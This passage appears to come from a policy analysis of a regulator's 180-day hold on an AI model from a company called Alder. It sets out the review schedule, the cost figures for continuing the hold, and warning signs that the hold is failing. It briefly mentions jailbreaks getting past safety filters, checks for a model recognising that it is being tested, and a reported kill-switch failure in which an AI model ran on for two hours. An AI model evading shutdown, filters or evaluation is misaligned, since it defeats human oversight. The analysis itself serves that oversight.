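6. Evaluators must send results to Alder and the regulator on the same day and publish a summary within two weeks, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.
7. Alder may appeal at any time, and a judge must rule within 21 days.
8. The hold ends on day 180. The regulator may extend it once, by up to 60 days, to finish a named test or repair.

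| Review | What the regulator must have by then | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | Results from old logs and long runs on existing simulations; a first outside attack on the filters; a count of the planted faults found; a shutdown drill; volunteers for the laboratory study | If the filters for biology and hacking stop at least four in five week-long attacks, Alder may release everything else |
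| Day 90 | Reports from the red team, the novice study on paper and the outside evaluators, including a check for test recognition; early laboratory results; a working part of the new simulation | The hold ends unless the regulator publishes a reason to wait for the last two tests |
| Day 180 | Final results from the laboratory study and the new simulation | The hold ends, apart from the single extension |

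The four-in-five figure comes from the earlier calculation, in which filters had to prevent at least 78% of the harm from the dangerous functions. The share of attacks that fail is an imperfect measure of the harm prevented, because thousands of people can use one published jailbreak. The regulator should therefore also consider how easily others could copy the attacks that succeeded.

The shutdown drill is there because shutdown systems do fail. According to Fladgate, an automated kill switch failed on 20 September 2026, and the AI model it should have stopped ran for over two hours until engineers shut it down by hand.

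If testing had found no faults by day 90, the remaining risk would be about 1%. Three more months of testing would find about 37% of any remaining faults and cost the public $3 billion. On those figures, the regulator should continue the hold only if it thinks releasing a faulty model would cost more than about $800 billion on average. It could have a better reason to continue if the laboratory study was going well and could detect a danger that the earlier tests could not. If the study was so far behind that it would not finish by day 240, the last possible day of the hold, the regulator should stop waiting for it.

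If testing revealed a serious fault, Alder could release the model once it had repaired the fault and outsiders had retested it. If the repair took longer than the extension allowed, the regulator could issue a new order based on a known danger, which would be much easier to defend in court than the first. If testing revealed no serious fault and Alder met its own deadlines, the hold could last eight months at most and cost the public about $8 billion.

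### Signs that a hold is failing

| Failure | Early signs | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Idle months | No new result for 30 days; reserved computers stand unused | End the hold if a review's results are missing through no fault of Alder's |
| Moving standards | A new test appears just after Alder passes the old ones | Allow new tests only in response to new facts |
| Political targeting | Other companies' models have the same gaps but face no hold | Apply the trigger to every company and publish the results |
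| Renamed models | A "new" model gives nearly the same answers and has the same faults | Cover derived models and repeat the old tests on them |
| Evaluators without staff or access | Unfilled posts; heavy redactions; findings based on Alder's summaries | Confirm staff before the hold and settle access disputes within days |
| Automatic renewal | The regulator extends nearly every hold, for reasons that would fit any model | Cap extensions and let a judge reject them |

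Some of these signs can be misleading. A standard sometimes has to change, for example if somebody publishes a new kind of jailbreak in the third month. The regulator should then also run the new attack on models already on the market. If it tests only Alder's model, it is probably looking for a reason to continue the hold. A new version number is not suspicious in itself, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed a real attempt to repair its predecessor.

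Political targeting is the hardest failure to detect, because even a fair rule will often apply first to the company with the most capable model. One check is to remove the companies' names from the evaluation records and ask outside reviewers which models meet the trigger. With so few developers, the reviewers may guess whose records they are reading, but they would still have to explain in writing why one model met the trigger and another did not. If the regulator held back a model that the reviewers had cleared, Alder's lawyers could show the judge their explanation.
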